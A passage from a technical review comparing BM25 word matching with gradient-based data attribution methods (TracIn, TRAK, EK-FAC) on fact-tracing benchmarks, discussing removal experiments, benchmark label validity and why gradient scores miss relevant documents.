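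The scores for TracIn and the embeddings are also upper bounds, because each method again ranked a small candidate set instead of all 3.19 million examples. This makes BM25's loss here less convincing, although the same setup strengthened the evidence for its win on FTRACE-TREx.

BM25's MRR rose from 77.55 on the real facts to 87.69 on the invented ones, where the names varied. BM25 lost because the other methods improved far more, and at least two changes besides the varied names could have helped them.

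First, the facts were new to the model. Akyürek and colleagues designed the dataset partly to avoid saturation, the loss of gradient signal on facts that a model already predicts confidently. They also made the relations random so that the model couldn't infer one fact from another.

Second, the ranking task was easier. Favouring every example with the same answer as the query gave an MRR of 36.47, compared with 14.50 on FTRACE-TREx. The sentences are also short and uniform, without the dates, titles and subordinate clauses of an encyclopedia.

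### Training a model on swapped answers

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 against a wider range of gradient methods. They argue that earlier fact-tracing benchmarks are biased towards methods that detect shared words, and try to remove this advantage by training models on false answers.

They chose 20 answer entities from an existing collection of factual prompts and set aside 10% of the prompts with those answers for testing. In half of the remaining prompts for each entity, they replaced the answer with another entity of a similar kind, such as Google for Microsoft. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training examples. After fine-tuning a model on these, they kept the test prompts for which it gave the swapped answer in all five runs. An attribution method then had to find the training examples responsible for the swap.

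In one example, a training prompt says that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada, when the correct answer is Italy. The fine-tuned model then completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada", although the correct answer is again Italy. The caciocavallo example counts as a proponent of this query because it also replaces Italy with Canada.

This task differs from the one in FTRACE-TREx. The test prompts were held out, so the training data may not include any statement about where Ferrero died. The model generalised from false statements about other subjects, and the task is to retrieve those statements. BM25 can't rely on matching the subject's name, because a proponent is usually about a different subject.

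The swap still leaves some shared wording. The query and the proponent both have the answer "Canada", and some prompts will also share words for the relation. This probably explains why BM25 still did quite well.

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on a small version of FTRACE-TREx, with 285 queries, ten proponents for each, and 6,708 training examples in total. The table gives the MRR on both tasks, multiplied by 100.

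| Method | Swapped: Pythia-1B | Swapped: Llama-3.2-1B | Swapped: Llama-3.1-8B | FTRACE: Pythia-1B | FTRACE: Llama-3.2-1B | FTRACE: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.1 | 68.3 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| Embeddings | 79.0 | 75.8 | 96.5 | 23.1 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| Gradient dot product | 76.8 | 78.6 | 30.3 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient cosine | 83.6 | 83.9 | 97.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 | 46.5 |
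| LESS | 77.2 | 80.7 | 99.1 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 1.0 |
| DataInf | 76.5 | 78.5 | – | 12.9 | 3.2 | – |
| EK-FAC | 76.6 | 88.1 | – | 19.7 | 8.3 | – |

LESS is a gradient-similarity method first developed to choose fine-tuning data. DataInf and EK-FAC approximate influence functions. Jiao and colleagues did not run either of these two on the 8-billion-parameter model because both required too much computation.

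On the swapped answers, gradient cosine beat BM25 for all three models, by 6.5, 15.6 and 14.4 points. It led by more on recall@50, finding 49% to 63% of the proponents, compared with 24% to 31% for BM25. Every other gradient method also beat BM25 on recall, except the plain dot product on the largest model.

Data attribution did not consistently beat the baselines in MRR, although Jiao and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" them. On Pythia-1B, three of the five gradient methods scored slightly below BM25, and LESS led it by only 0.1 points. On the largest model, the dot product was 52 points behind BM25. Embeddings beat BM25 in both MRR and recall for every model. On the largest one, they almost tied with gradient cosine, at 96.5 against 97.0 in MRR and 62.5% against 62.6% in recall.

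The results for the smaller models are also based on very few queries. The size of the training set implies that about 275 prompts were held out. Pythia-1B gave the swapped answer to 9.1% of them, or about 25, and Llama-3.2-1B to 13.6%, or about 37. With 25 queries, moving the first proponent from second place to first on three of them would raise the MRR by 6 points, about the size of gradient cosine's lead on Pythia-1B. Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 43.6%, or about 120, so its results are more reliable.

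Gradients beat embeddings more clearly in a removal test on the same task. Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the model. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the swapped answer 27.3% of the time after they deleted BM25's examples, 20.2% after they deleted the embeddings' examples, and 1.0% after they deleted gradient cosine's examples.

The differences were smaller for the other two models. The results also don't include a run with ten random examples deleted, so some of the drop may come from retraining itself. But gradient cosine and embeddings scored almost the same on ranking for the largest model, which suggests that the gradients contain some information about causes that the ranking scores don't measure.

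On FTRACE-TREx the order reversed, and BM25 led the best gradient method by 33 points on Pythia-1B, 48 on Llama-3.2-1B and 38.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. The models and methods were the same, which is strong evidence that the winner depends on the benchmark as well as on the quality of the attribution method.

Jiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared wording. But BM25's MRR didn't fall much on the swapped task, where it lost, just as it hadn't on FTRACE-SYNTH. Compared with FTRACE-TREx, BM25's MRR was 9 points higher for Pythia-1B, 11 lower for Llama-3.2-1B and 2 lower for Llama-3.1-8B, while gradient cosine's rose by 49 to 57 points. BM25's recall fell from 87% to 31% on the largest model, but these figures aren't comparable because the number of proponents per query differs. A query has only ten in the small FTRACE-TREx but about 60 on average in the swapped task, so 50 results usually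 can't contain them all.

### Rewording the question

Another way to test the effect of wording is to keep the facts the same and change how the question is asked. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, did this with 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles. They further trained nine language models on the articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked each model five short questions per article. An attribution method had to find a document that supported the model's response.

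The researchers asked each question as written and in four altered forms. One form replaced many of the question's content words with unrelated words and gave the model a key. The others put the question inside a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly. The researchers also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but leave out or change the facts needed for the answer. Word matching should rank these distractors too highly.

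The experiment would be a good test of BM25, but its eleven retrieval baselines don't include it. The only two that match words directly use MinHash, a technique for detecting near-duplicate texts. Li and colleagues didn't run any gradient method either, so we can't tell from their results how BM25's score changes with the wording or whether gradients would do better.

MinHash isn't a valid proxy for BM25. It estimates the overlap between two sets of short word sequences, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. If a response contains three such sequences and an article contains 300, the overlap is at most 0.01 even when the article contains the whole response. Unlike BM25, MinHash gives a rare name no more weight than a common phrase. It found a correct document in its top ten for at most 0.5% of questions even before rewording, so its failure on the reworded questions doesn't show how rewording affects BM25.

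The other nine baselines compare texts by their embeddings. The table gives recall@10 for Llama-3.1-8B, defined here as the percentage of questions with at least one correct document in the top ten. SBERT is a standard sentence embedding model. The last row is the supervised ranker that Li and colleagues trained for this task.

| Method | Original question | Words replaced | Role-play | Irrelevant text | Indirect |
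|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, response only | 3.7 | 35.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 |
| SBERT, question and response | 28.9 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| Supervised ranker | 76.7 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 18.2 |

With the question included, SBERT did worse on every altered form of it. When SBERT used only the response, replacing the question's words raised its recall almost tenfold. A likely reason is that the language model answered the original questions very briefly and the altered ones at greater length, which gave SBERT more text to match. Li and colleagues mention that leftover word overlap in the responses could explain similar results on smaller models.

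BM25 would probably also do worse without the names in the question, because they contribute most of its score. But it could still find the article if the response repeated the subject's name. Rewording the question also changes the response, so part of any drop could come from the model giving worse answers. Worse answers may be why even the supervised ranker fell to 18.2 on indirect questions.

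### Which features of a benchmark predict the winner?

The table lists the direct comparisons between BM25 and gradient methods. Each score is an MRR multiplied by 100, and the last column gives the highest score of any gradient method.

| Benchmark and model | Do proponents name the query's subject? | Was the answer new to the model? | BM25 | Embeddings | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREx, mT5-base (Akyürek and colleagues) | Yes, usually in the same form | Partly | 77.6 | 64.3 | 62.4 |
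| FTRACE-TREx, Llama-3.1-8B (Jiao and colleagues) | Yes, usually in the same form | Probably not, for many queries | 85.0 | 50.0 | 46.5 |
| FTRACE-SYNTH, mT5-base (Akyürek and colleagues) | Yes, in any of four forms | Yes | 87.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Swapped answers, Llama-3.1-8B (Jiao and colleagues) | Usually not | Yes | 82.6 | 96.5 | 99.1 |

BM25 loses when the proponents don't repeat the subject's name in the same form as the query, and wins when they do. Rewording only the rest of the sentence doesn't seem to make it lose. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, none of the fact-stating documents use the queries' format, but BM25 still performs well because the documents and queries contain the same invented function names.

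The novelty of the answers predicts the winner in this table just as well as shared wording does. It also explains why the gradient scores vary more than BM25's, which shared wording doesn't. BM25 never uses the model, so its score should stay about the same when the facts are new, while gradient scores should rise because the model has something to learn. Across the four rows, BM25's MRR varies by only about 10 points, while the gradient scores more than double from lowest to highest.

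Saturation can't be the whole explanation either, because the embeddings improved almost as much, and they use no gradients that could have vanished on the real facts. The two artificial tasks must be easier for any method that uses the model. This could be because their sentences are uniform, because they involve few entities, or because matching the answer is often enough on the swapped task.

Yu and colleagues similarly point out that the benchmarks where BM25 wins differ from those where it loses in training data, query construction and task, so we can't tell why the published results disagree. The two tests by Jiao and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison because they use the same models and methods, but they differ in the facts, the number of proponents and the definition of a proponent.

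A much cleaner test would be to give each entity in FTRACE-SYNTH a single name and leave everything else unchanged. This would restore the shared wording while keeping the facts new to the model. If BM25 then matched TracIn's precision of 99.5, the four names per entity would explain BM25's loss. The experiment still wouldn't explain why TracIn does so much worse on real facts.

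## Are the documents that state a fact the ones that taught it to the model?

BM25's lead on FTRACE-TREx shows that it is good at finding sentences labeled as stating a given fact. But the labels record only whether a sentence states the fact, so a method that perfectly measured each sentence's effect on the model could still do badly. The benchmark would penalize it for giving a low score to a sentence that states the fact but had no effect on the model, or a high score to one that changed the model a great deal without stating the fact. If such cases are common, BM25 may win simply because the benchmark is a search task.

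Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative attributions from contributive ones. A corroborative attribution is a source that supports what the model wrote, and it need not come from the training data. A contributive attribution is a training source that strongly influenced the model to write it. In their notation, a test for corroboration needs only the output and the source, whereas a test for contribution also needs the model. BM25 does not use the model, so it can find contributing documents only if they resemble corroborating ones. Worledge and colleagues describe FTRACE-TREx as a benchmark that uses contributive methods to look for corroborative sources.

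### How stating and teaching can come apart

mT5 had already read Wikipedia during pretraining, so the text that taught it a fact may lie outside the fine-tuning data altogether. A fine-tuning sentence can then state the fact perfectly and still deserve little credit.

Akyürek and colleagues suggest that when many sentences repeat a fact, the influence may spread across all of them and leave each with only a weak signal. A removal test can avoid this problem by deleting all of these sentences together.

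Some sentences only imply a fact, as in the Obama and Honolulu example, and a model may need to combine several of them to infer it. The *TRAK* paper gives the hypothetical example of a query about which country has the largest pyramid. Neither "The largest pyramid is in Giza" nor "Giza is a city in Egypt" would count as a proponent, but a model that learned both could work out the answer.

Other sentences teach the pattern of a relation. In another example from the same paper, a model learns to call a person from Korea "Korean" by reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. This could matter a lot on FTRACE-TREx, where all queries about a relation share one template. Once a model has learned that "used to communicate in" is followed by a language, it might guess "Dutch" from the name "van Mander" alone. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues more generally that models don't usually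 learn facts in isolation, because text about something else can give them enough information to answer correctly or make an educated guess.

A sentence can also state a fact without teaching it well. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports fine-tuning language models on invented facts about countries, cities and animals. Text that put two names side by side readily taught the models that the names go together, but the models learned the factual association itself more easily from text that only implied it.

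Retraining without a set of documents is the natural way to test which of them mattered, but the result needs some care. A model answers correctly when the right answer scores higher than its best rival. Suppose, in an invented example, that this margin is the sum of three contributions:

$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{pretraining}}+\underbrace{1.5}_{\text{sentences that state the fact}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{sentences that teach the pattern}}=2.5$$

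The model is still right if we remove either the sentences that state the fact, which leaves a margin of 1, or the sentences that teach the pattern, which leaves a margin of 0.5. Its answer changes only if we remove both sets, which lowers the margin to −1. A removal test can therefore show that the model didn't need a set of documents, but not that the documents contributed nothing.

### TRAK's removal test

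*TRAK* introduced a gradient method of the same name and then used it to test the benchmark's labels. The method treats the trained model as if it were a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. For a single model, the score is

$$\text{TRAK}(d,q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(d)\cdot(1-p_d).$$

Here $\phi$ is the gradient of the log-odds of the correct tokens, after a random projection compresses it to a few thousand numbers. $\Phi$ stacks these compressed gradients for all the training documents, and $p_d$ is the probability the model gives to the correct tokens of document $d$. The matrix in the middle serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian in an influence function. The full method averages over several separately trained models.

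On FTRACE-TREx, TRAK got an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. The experiment used mT5-small (300 million parameters) to save computation. The smaller model may partly explain why TracIn did so much worse than in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments on mT5-base, though they also put a lot of effort into tuning TracIn.

TRAK was much better than TracIn but still far behind BM25. To find out why, the researchers took 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning and made three smaller training sets, each leaving out a different collection of examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained model eight times on each set and counted how many of the 50 facts it got wrong.

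| Examples left out | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All annotated proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

In the last row, the deletion left no sentence in the fine-tuning data with a label for any of the 50 facts, but the models still got 88% of them right. BM25's selection was slightly larger than TRAK's, so the number of deleted examples can't explain why deleting TRAK's selection had a larger effect.

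The paper gives three possible reasons for the mismatch, many of which Akyürek and colleagues had already raised. The labels may contain errors, though the paper says errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model may combine facts, as in the pyramid example, or learn from the form of a sentence, as in the Korean example. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The paper concludes that TRAK's low MRR is an artifact of the benchmark, not a flaw in TRAK. It argues that ordinary search may be good enough to find documents that support a fact, but only a method that depends on the model can find the ones that caused its output, a task the paper calls "behavior tracing".

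This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The test supports the claim that TRAK found more of the examples that mattered than BM25 did. But models trained without the examples TRAK selected still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, so TRAK may have missed many others that mattered.

### A second test with equal removals

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with more methods and a stricter design. They fine-tuned mT5-small on the benchmark's 1.56 million masked examples, which raised its accuracy from 10.7% to 33.7%. The model got 8,437 facts wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The researchers drew 50 of these that it could already answer halfway through fine-tuning, to avoid facts that it happened to get right only at the end.

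These 50 facts have 11,522 proponents in total, about 230 each. For each method, Yu and colleagues removed 2,000, then 5,000, then 11,522 examples. They chose each set by taking the next-ranked example for each fact in turn, skipping any they had already removed. As a control, they also retrained the model with nothing removed. It got 86% of the 50 facts right on average, and they measured each method's drop in accuracy from there.

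The table gives the fall in percentage points, with one standard error. EK-FAC is the approximation to influence functions that Jiao and colleagues also tested. "Log-odds" marks the variants that replace the usual loss with the negative log-odds, whose gradient stays large when the model is confident. "Top 10" marks those that also score an example by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens.

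| Method | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Share of proponents in the largest set | Fall on other facts of the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 | 20 ± 3 | 32 ± 3 | 46 ± 3 | 28% | 13.9 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 ± 3 | 28 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 17% | 10.9 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds, top 10 | 11 ± 1 | 16 ± 2 | 23 ± 2 | 18% | 7.7 |
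| BM25 | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 15 ± 5 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Annotated proponents | 4 | 4 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 100% | 1.1 |
| TRAK, as published | 9 ± 3 | 10 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 3 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 8% | 3.1 |

Removing every annotated proponent lowered the model's accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of the proponents, lowered it by 15 points. The best version of EK-FAC selected only 28% of the proponents, but removing its selection lowered accuracy by 46 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the documents that matter to the retrained model are mostly not the annotated ones.

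The results also bear on the reasons the TRAK paper gave. If the labels had missed many sentences that state the facts in ordinary wording, BM25 should have found many of them, and deleting its selection should have hurt the model badly. A fall of only 15 points suggests that missing labels aren't the main explanation, though both BM25 and the labels could still have missed sentences that use quite different wording.

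It is harder to say how much of the 46 points comes from sentences that don't state the facts. Deleting all the proponents lowered accuracy by 9 points, so deleting 28% of them would presumably lower it by no more than that on its own. But the other sentences may not account for all the rest by themselves. As in the invented example above, a model may have two sufficient sources for an answer, so that accuracy falls steeply only when both are deleted. Deleting EK-FAC's selection except for the proponents would distinguish these possibilities.

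### Does a gradient method always find better causes than BM25?

As published, TRAK and the plain gradient dot product did no better than BM25 at the largest removal size, with falls of 8 and 7 points against BM25's 15. TRAK led at the smaller sizes, by 9 points to 3 and then 10 to 5, but its fall stopped growing while BM25's continued. The claim that gradient methods find the documents that taught a fact, while BM25 finds those that state it, therefore holds for EK-FAC as published, but for TRAK and the gradient dot product only after Yu and colleagues changed the loss.

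BM25's figure is also less certain than the others. Yu and colleagues reused earlier runs for BM25 and the annotated proponents, with three retraining seeds at the largest size and at most two at the smaller ones, while the gradient methods had eight. BM25's standard error of 5 points is the largest in the table, and it is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. EK-FAC as published leads BM25 by 15 points, a little under three times the combined standard error, so the lead is probably real. Its best version leads by 31 points, more than five times the combined error. The 6-point difference between BM25 and the annotated proponents could easily be chance.

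The standard errors cover only the variation between retraining runs, not the choice of facts. With 50 facts, each fact accounts for 2 points. If a method removes the answers to about half of the facts in a population, sampling 50 facts at random would add a standard error of about 7 points. This affects comparisons between methods less, because they were all tested on the same facts. Samples tend to be small in this kind of work because retraining takes so much computation. For example, the retraining check in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) used five queries.

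The harder question is why TRAK as published lost 34 points in one test and 8 in the other. The two experiments used the same model and the same benchmark, but they differ in several ways:

| | *TRAK* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the TRAK scores | 10, trained on random subsets | 1 |
| Tokens that count towards the score | Answer and formatting markers | Answer only |
| Baseline for the fall | 100% | A retrained control, 86% on average |
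| Examples removed | Each fact's top 500, or all proponents | Same number for every method |
| Choice of facts | Learned during fine-tuning | Also right halfway through fine-tuning |

The baseline is the easiest difference to work through. A model retrained with a new seed gets some facts wrong even if nobody deletes anything. The TRAK paper counts those errors as part of the fall:

$$\underbrace{100-a}_{\text{reported fall}}=\underbrace{(c-a)}_{\text{effect of deletion}}+\underbrace{(100-c)}_{\text{errors from retraining}}$$

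where $a$ is the accuracy after deletion and $c$ is the accuracy of a retrained control. In the experiment of Yu and colleagues, $100-c$ was 14 points on average. If it was anything like that in the earlier test, the reported falls of 10% for BM25 and 12% for the proponents could be nothing but retraining errors.

However, the baseline doesn't affect the 24-point difference between TRAK and BM25, because the same errors appear in both figures and cancel. It can't explain the disagreement about TRAK either. BM25's fall was only 10 points, so unless deleting its selection improved the model, retraining errors can't account for much more than 10 points. This leaves an effect of around 24 points for TRAK, three times what Yu and colleagues found.

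The number of models behind the scores seems a more likely cause. In the TRAK paper's tests on images, TRAK predicted the effects of deletion much better when it averaged over more models, and Yu and colleagues used only one. The earlier test also removed about 50% more examples, but this probably matters less, because the fall didn't grow with the number removed in the later test. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so the cause is still a guess.

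The two tests gave similar results for BM25 and for the annotated proponents. Deleting the annotated proponents caused a drop of at most 12 points in the first test and about 9 in the second. Deleting BM25's selection caused a drop of at most 10 points in the first and about 15 in the second.

### Damage to other facts

Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy on 5,797 other facts that share a relation with one of the 50. Deleting the documents EK-FAC selected under the log-odds loss lowered accuracy on these facts by 13.9 points, or 15.3 when every token counted. On facts from other relations, deleting any method's selection changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

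The highest-ranked examples plausibly include many that teach the pattern of a relation, a reading Yu and colleagues share. If the model loses enough sentences about who spoke which language, it gets worse at the whole category. These examples helped cause the 50 answers, so a causal method is right to find them. But they also helped cause hundreds of others, and someone who asked where the model learned about van Mander probably wouldn't be satisfied with a sentence about a Surinamese writer.

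Subtracting the fall on the other facts of the same relations gives a rough estimate of the fall specific to the 50 facts. This reduces the figure for EK-FAC's best version from 46 points to 32, for EK-FAC as published from 30 to 19, for the log-odds dot product from 23 to 15, and for BM25 from 15 to about 13. The figure for the annotated proponents barely changes, at 8 points.

On this measure, published EK-FAC's lead over BM25 shrinks to 6 or 7 points, not much more than BM25's standard error, though the best version of EK-FAC is still clearly ahead. BM25's selection did less harm to the target facts than EK-FAC's, but also much less harm to their neighbours. The subtraction is crude, because a document's effect on a whole relation is a real effect and because some relations include more of the 50 facts than others. But it is closer to what matters to someone who wants to remove a single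 false claim without damaging the facts around it.

### Training from scratch

Both removal tests start each retrained model from the same mT5 checkpoint, whose pretraining already included Wikipedia. The small effect of deleting the proponents may therefore reflect what mT5 had already learned more than whether such sentences teach facts in general.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoid this problem by training GPT-2-style models from scratch. They trained one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and counted a fact as learned only if the model answered all three phrasings of the question correctly.

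For each fact a model had learned, the researchers deleted every sentence containing both its names. If one of the names had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted sentences containing only that name. They then trained a new model on the remaining text. On facts whose names occurred together at least ten times in the original text, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the other collection.

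Sindlinger and colleagues describe this as a much smaller effect than they found for rules of grammar. But the fall in overall accuracy understates how many facts were lost. The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5% of 3,221 facts, or about 660, and the new model failed on 261 of these, about 40%. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points because the new model also correctly answered about 160 questions that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model that has read less about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Those gains involve facts that the deletion didn't target, so they aren't evidence about whether the deleted sentences mattered. For the other collection, the new model failed on 52 of about 113 facts, or 46%.

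Some of these facts would have changed in any second training run, but Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how many. Requiring the model to be right under three phrasings probably makes such changes more common. They also deleted more than the sentences that state the facts. Still, 40% is much more than the 9 points out of 86 that mT5 lost in the test by Yu and colleagues. The difference is what one would expect if mT5 had already learned much of the knowledge in pretraining, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

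However, about 60% of the Wikipedia model's facts survived. This model had no earlier training, so it must have got those answers from sentences that didn't contain both names or that the search for names and their aliases missed.

*Rewriting History* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by editing batches of training data and retraining from saved checkpoints. When the researchers swapped in documents that contained both names of a fact, accuracy on those facts rose above its original level, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. So these documents do teach facts, but the results also suggest that documents missing one or both names contribute to what the model learns.

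Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the sentences that influence functions ranked highest, using only facts that the model lost after the deletion. With the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 19% of the top ten sentences contained both names and 66% contained one. Others contained neither name but did have the phrase for the relation, such as "capital of", sometimes with the wrong names.

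Some of these sentences may not be hidden causes. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments rank highly because their method rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. They didn't retrain the model without the highest-ranked sentences, so we can't tell from their results which single-name sentences are useful and which rank highly because of the rescaling.

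### What the labels can't explain

The removal tests cast doubt on whether BM25's MRR on FTRACE-TREx measures how well it finds causes, but they don't show that gradient methods would win if the labels were causal. On the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from invented functions, the model can't have known the facts before fine-tuning and could only have learned them from the documents that define each function, so the labels record causes as nearly as any benchmark's do. BM25 still recovered practically all of the right documents. EK-FAC, the best of the gradient methods as published, recovered 59% on average even without distractors, so on this benchmark the gradient methods missed documents that had taught the model the answer.

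## Why do gradient scores miss documents that state the fact?

Bad labels can't explain why gradient methods missed so many documents about the invented functions, so at least some of the misses must come from how these methods compute their scores. Akyürek and colleagues found several defects in the scores on the first benchmark. Yu and colleagues later found two more, which matter a great deal when the model has learned its training documents well.

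### Large gradients and the optimiser

A plain dot product favours documents with large gradients, and according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, gradient lengths within one training set can differ by several orders of magnitude. If an unrelated page's gradient is 1,000 times as long as a relevant page's, the unrelated page with a cosine of only 0.001 with the query gets the same score as the relevant page with a cosine of 1.

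Akyürek and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing one of TracIn's settings at a time and retuning the others. The table shows the change in MRR on facts the model learned during fine-tuning.

| Change to TracIn | Pretraining checkpoints | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| No unit normalisation | −32.9 ± 2.1 | −3.4 ± 4.9 |
| No rescaling to match the optimiser | −7.2 ± 2.3 | −3.8 ± 4.8 |
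| Best single checkpoint instead of three | +0.6 ± 2.2 | +0.5 ± 6.4 |
| End-of-sequence marker counted as part of the answer | −24.8 ± 3.8 | +5.5 ± 4.6 |

Without unit normalisation, TracIn's MRR with pretraining checkpoints falls from 62.4 to about 29.5. The baseline that favours every example with the right answer scores 14.5, so normalisation accounts for about two thirds of TracIn's lead over it. This reliance on normalisation is awkward for the theory behind TracIn, because a normalised score no longer estimates the change in the query's loss.

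With fine-tuning checkpoints, normalisation makes only a 3.4-point difference, which is within the error. A likely reason is that the pretraining checkpoints come from early in training (steps 5,100 to 15,300), when the model still predicted some texts very badly. Fine-tuning on the masked sentences probably brought their losses closer together.

The optimiser matters because TracIn's derivation assumes that each training step moves the parameters straight against the gradient. Adafactor, the optimiser behind the rescaling in the table, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If $g_j$ is the gradient for parameter $j$ and $v_j$ is the running average of its square, a step on document $d$ lowers the query's loss by about

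$$\eta\sum_j\frac{g_j(q)\,g_j(d)}{\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

A parameter that gets large gradients from almost every document therefore counts for less, much as it does with the inverse Hessian. Omitting this down-weighting lowers performance by 7.2 points with pretraining checkpoints.

The last row of the table shows that TracIn lost almost 25 points with pretraining checkpoints when the end-of-sequence marker, a single formatting token, counted as part of the answer. Akyürek and colleagues explain that mT5's pretraining had taught it to fill several blanks in a row, so it gave a low probability to the text ending after one. A low-probability token has a large gradient, and this one seems to have outweighed the answer's gradient.

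### Why did the embedding layer work best?

TracIn did best when it used only the embedding layer, where two texts can score above zero only if they share tokens. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) had already reported that this layer worked best, and proposed the cancellation effect as an explanation. Suppose one document raises a parameter by 10 and another lowers it by 9.9. Training changes the parameter by just 0.1, but a gradient score still assigns each document a large influence through it. Cancellation should happen more often in later layers, where all texts share the same parameters, than in the embedding layer, where a token's vector gets gradients only from texts that contain the token.

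Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the explanation and the choice of layer. They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks and fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on the noisy data. They then scored the training examples using different layers and, for each layer, removed the 30% ranked least helpful and retrained. The middle attention layers worked better than the embedding layer, and the amount of cancellation in a layer didn't reliably predict how useful it was.

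These results don't necessarily conflict with those on FTRACE-TREx. Shared words help a lot in finding a sentence about Karel van Mander but little in finding a mislabeled movie review. If the embedding layer did best on FTRACE-TREx because it brings TracIn closer to word matching, its success there is weak evidence of where a model stores what it learned.

### The gradient depends on which words are masked

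BM25 matches every word in a sentence, while the gradient of an FTRACE-TREx example comes from the loss on the masked words, with the rest of the sentence serving only as context. Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Training on it with "Warsaw" masked makes "Warsaw" more likely after her name. Masking "Marie Curie" instead changes the model in a different way, by making her name more likely in a sentence about Warsaw.

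Chen and colleagues found that TracIn missed sentences that supported a fact but had a different part of it masked than the query did. It tended to retrieve sentences with the same masked word as the query, probably because predicting the same word produces similar gradients.

The detailed results of Akyürek and colleagues show how strong this tendency is. With fine-tuning checkpoints, TracIn's MRR was 99.5 for finding a sentence with the right answer but only 48.6 for finding one with the whole fact. (The 99.5 is in the column labeled "subject", but the baseline that matches only answers gets 98.1 there, so the headings are probably in the wrong order.) TracIn's first result therefore almost always had the right answer but was often about something else.

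This is a serious defect in a tool for finding sources, since a reader doesn't care which word of a sentence was masked during training. For a causal method, though, the low score may be correct, because training a model to predict "Curie" in a sentence about Warsaw might do little to help it predict "Warsaw" in a sentence about Curie. FTRACE-TREx reduces the problem by giving each sentence the score of its best masking, but this only helps if that score is high enough.

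### Does saturation explain the poor results from fine-tuning checkpoints?

Of the possible explanations, Akyürek and colleagues emphasise saturation most. When a model already assigns a fact high probability, its loss on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. This can happen with either the query or the training document. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls the effect on documents a "low-loss penalty". An example that the model predicts confidently appears to have had no influence, even if the model is confident because it trained on that example.

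That paper proposes unit normalisation, which removes this penalty on documents. Applying it to the query's gradient also removes a similar penalty on checkpoints where the model already knew the answer.

Saturation could explain why TracIn's MRR on facts learned during fine-tuning was lower with fine-tuning checkpoints than with pretraining ones. The model might have learned many of the facts before the first fine-tuning checkpoint, at step 5,000, and had nothing left to learn about them.

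However, two other results from the same paper are hard to reconcile with saturation. If saturation were the problem, the scores should get worse at later checkpoints, as the model learns more of the facts. But the MRR hardly changed, going from 49.1 at step 5,000 to 47.3 at step 10,000 and 48.7 at step 30,000.

Akyürek and colleagues also ran TracIn on facts that the model had learned during pretraining. Since the model already knew these facts when fine-tuning began, saturation should have ruined the scores from fine-tuning checkpoints. They were 10 points *higher* than the scores from pretraining checkpoints:

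| When the model learned the facts | TracIn MRR, pretraining checkpoints | TracIn MRR, fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| During pretraining | 54.5 | 64.2 |
| During fine-tuning | 62.4 | 48.6 |

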